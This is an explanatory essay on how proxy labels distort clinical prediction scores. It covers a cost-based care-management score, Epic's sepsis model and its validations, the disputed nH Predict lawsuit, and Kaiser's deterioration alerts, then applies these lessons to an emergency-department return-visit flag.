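Many American health systems use a commercial score to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help. The goal is to find the people who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score that predicted each patient's health costs instead of their need for help. Sick people cost more on average, and costs are easy to find in insurance records, but patients only run up costs if they get care.

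Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every two months, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other loses a day's pay for each appointment and misses half of them, and her care costs $7,000. A score trained to predict cost ranks the first woman higher, although a care manager could probably do more for the second.

In the United States, Black patients on average have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

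The researchers could see the problem because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their scores. Checking the score only against costs, its target, would not have revealed the problem, since it predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

They then trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, the share was 26.7%. They also worked with the score's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. Even the better label is imperfect, because a chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it.

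### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so a useful alert has to reach staff before they have recognised the illness. Epic, the records software company whose readmission score Duke monitored, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The model's labels came from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and the recorded onset was the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

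*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the cases it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

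Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would produce fewer false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. Signs that clinicians suspected sepsis included orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test that helps detect sepsis).

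| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that clinicians suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria, and the model counted antibiotics among its predictors. Much of its apparent accuracy therefore came from data about clinicians' actions.

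The drop is partly because sepsis is hard to predict early. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. The Epic model's reliance on orders therefore probably explains only some of its loss.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own records, using the published Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only the new version's scores from before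 clinicians acted, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

Much of that improvement probably came from changing the target and fitting the model to each hospital. Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

The new label still depends partly on what clinicians do. The study counted an infection only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it missed sepsis that nobody treated, and an alert can look correct because it prompted those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that recorded sepsis did not become more common after the new version was introduced, which suggests the alerts had little effect on the label.

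The label may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At two of Wong's four health systems, the typical correct alert came only about two to four hours before the patient met that definition. However, clinicians are often slower in practice than when reading a written case, and the typical correct alert still came before they acted.

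The study did not test whether the new version saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

After a fall or an operation, many older Americans go from hospital to a nursing facility for rehabilitation. The goal is to give them as much care as they need. UnitedHealth, a large insurer that sells private Medicare Advantage plans, manages these stays through its subsidiary naviHealth. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. The software uses the length of earlier patients' stays as a proxy for need.

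How staff used the forecast is disputed. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, summarises the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for almost a year of care until Lokken died.

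Potter also describes internal naviHealth documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, which is less than five hours on a 20-day forecast. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it calls nH Predict a tool that helps patients and care teams plan. Its care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case and decides.

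The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A doctor could sign every denial while the forecast influenced which cases reached the doctor. Evidence of how coordinators used the forecast would help settle this, as would the doctors' decisions in cases where they disagreed with it.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also goes beyond the evidence. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If patients appealed 0.2% of 100,000 denials, they would file 200 appeals and win 180. The other 99,800 denials might include many mistakes or few, and the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than average. Still, when so few people appeal, many mistakes can accumulate before anyone notices.

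No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used the forecast as alleged. In February 2025, a judge dismissed many of the claims but let the contract claims go ahead. Those claims depend on whether the company broke a promise that clinical staff and doctors would make its coverage decisions. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the court ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the software to override doctors' judgement.

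In August 2026, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the premiums it had filed with regulators. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) says customers overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review they were promised. Under the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

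Whatever the court finds, a forecast makes a bad limit on care. Suppose five patients with the same fracture need 10, 14, 17, 22 and 37 days of care. The average is 20 days, and that may be the best possible forecast. If an insurer stops paying at 20 days, two patients lose 19 days of care between them, and the three who needed less gain nothing. The recorded stays now average 16.2 days, so a model retrained on them would forecast about 16 days for the next such patient, which would lower the limit. There is no public evidence that naviHealth retrained its model this way, but using any score to limit the care it predicts carries this risk.

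### Alerts that went with fewer deaths

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which ran the Transitions Program described earlier, also uses software to predict which ward patients will soon die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Alerts go first to nurses at a remote centre. If they are concerned, they phone a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and works out a plan with the doctor. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the alert threshold before their hospital joined the programme with those who reached it afterwards. With the programme, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Kaiser introduced the programme at different hospitals at different times but didn't randomise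 them, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

A newer system summons the rapid response team automatically, without a phone call. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of this system by Nahass and colleagues. Fewer inpatients died after automatic notifications began, and the team was called out more often, but this too is only an association.

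The evidence for TREWS, a sepsis alert, is similar. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest to straightforward cases, and those patients could have done better anyway.

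The best evidence that the response to an alert matters comes from *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in about 600 patients in the ED of MetroHealth in Cleveland. For half of them, a flag appeared in the record and the software notified an ED pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial took place before Epic's second version existed, which Wong and colleagues later tested at MetroHealth and other hospitals. An alert doesn't have to be very accurate to help if someone is ready to act on it, though one trial at one hospital can't show how often this happens.

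A more complex model may add little to a simple one. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of 2.1 million encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. The researchers predicted death within 24 hours with NEWS, a standard score that nurses calculate from vital signs, and separately with a machine-learning model that also used blood tests and medical history.

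| Patients | Extra deaths correctly predicted by machine learning, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9 at most |
| Low risk (NEWS 0 to 4) | 0.9 |
| High risk (NEWS 7 or more) | 78.1 |

The complex model identified one more death than the simple score for every 128 high-risk patients, compared with one more for about every 11,000 low-risk patients. Part of this difference is unavoidable because high-risk patients die more often. The study also counted correct predictions, not lives saved. Still, the results give hospitals a reason to keep a simple score for most patients and try the complex model on those the simple score marks as high risk.

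An ED could test the same idea on its old records before buying a return-visit model. If a short checklist finds nearly as many return admissions among low-risk patients as the model does, the model is worth buying only if it does clearly better among other patients.

### How a return-visit flag compares

The table sets the three troubled scores beside Kaiser's alert and a return-visit flag.

| Score | What the label records | Response | When staff get it | Who gains from a better number |
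|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based score | Money spent on care | Extra help for selected patients | Well ahead | Health systems and insurers trying to cut costs |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis that clinicians recognised and billed | An alert, with the rest left to each hospital | Often after clinicians had acted | Hospitals that regulators judge on sepsis |
| nH Predict | Days that earlier patients stayed | Disputed in court | During the stay | The insurer, which pays for fewer days |
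| Kaiser's deterioration alert | Death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care | A nurse reviews it and phones the hospital | Hours before the crisis | Patients and the hospital |
| Return-visit flag | Return admissions | Up to the department | As the patient is about to leave | A hospital judged on its return rate |

These few well-known examples can only suggest a pattern. The kidney alert described earlier also concerned real harm and came with suggested tests, but patients did no better.

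**Closeness to harm.** The three troubled scores all learned from the care people had received, so anyone who needed care and didn't get it looked healthy. Kaiser's label is better because a death counts whether or not anyone noticed the patient was ill. Return admissions partly share the troubled scores' weakness, since a patient has to come back to be counted.

A department can check for this as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by taking patients with similar scores and comparing groups on a more direct measure of illness. Suppose 4% of flagged patients have a return admission, whether or not they need an interpreter. The score looks fair by that measure, but if 0.6% of flagged patients who need an interpreter die within 30 days, compared with 0.2% of the others, the score underestimates their risk. Because deaths are this rare, the department would need several years of records, or data from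 neighbouring departments, to be sure.

At Kaiser, everyone knows who reads the alert and whom they phone. A return-visit flag that only appears on a screen is closer to the first Epic model. Before switching the flag on, the department should write down who calls the patient, what they ask, and what they can offer. The nurse who calls the woman with abdominal pain needs to be able to bring her back that day if she has a fever, and needs someone to pass the problem to if she can't afford her tablets.

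**Timing.** A return-visit score arrives after the doctor has decided, so, like the sepsis model, it may add little. In the Michigan study, only 183 of the 843 cases the model correctly flagged, or 22%, were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. If the same share of the example department's 144 correct flags added new information, that would be about 31 patients a year, or one in every 116 flags.

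The department can estimate its own figure from old records by measuring how well the score predicts return admissions among patients for whom nobody had ordered a blood culture, a patient navigator or an early follow-up appointment. If the AUC falls to near 0.5 in that group, the score mainly reflects what the doctors already thought.

An insurer saves money when a stay ends early, while the patient suffers the consequences if the forecast was wrong. A hospital judged on its return rate has a milder version of the same conflict. Patients who are wrongly left unflagged are also in a weaker position than UnitedHealth's members, who receive a denial they can appeal, because an unflagged patient never learns that a call was possible.

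Any nurse or doctor should be able to add a patient the score did not flag to the call list, and the department should record how those patients fare. If they return and are admitted as often as flagged patients, the score is missing people whom staff can recognise.
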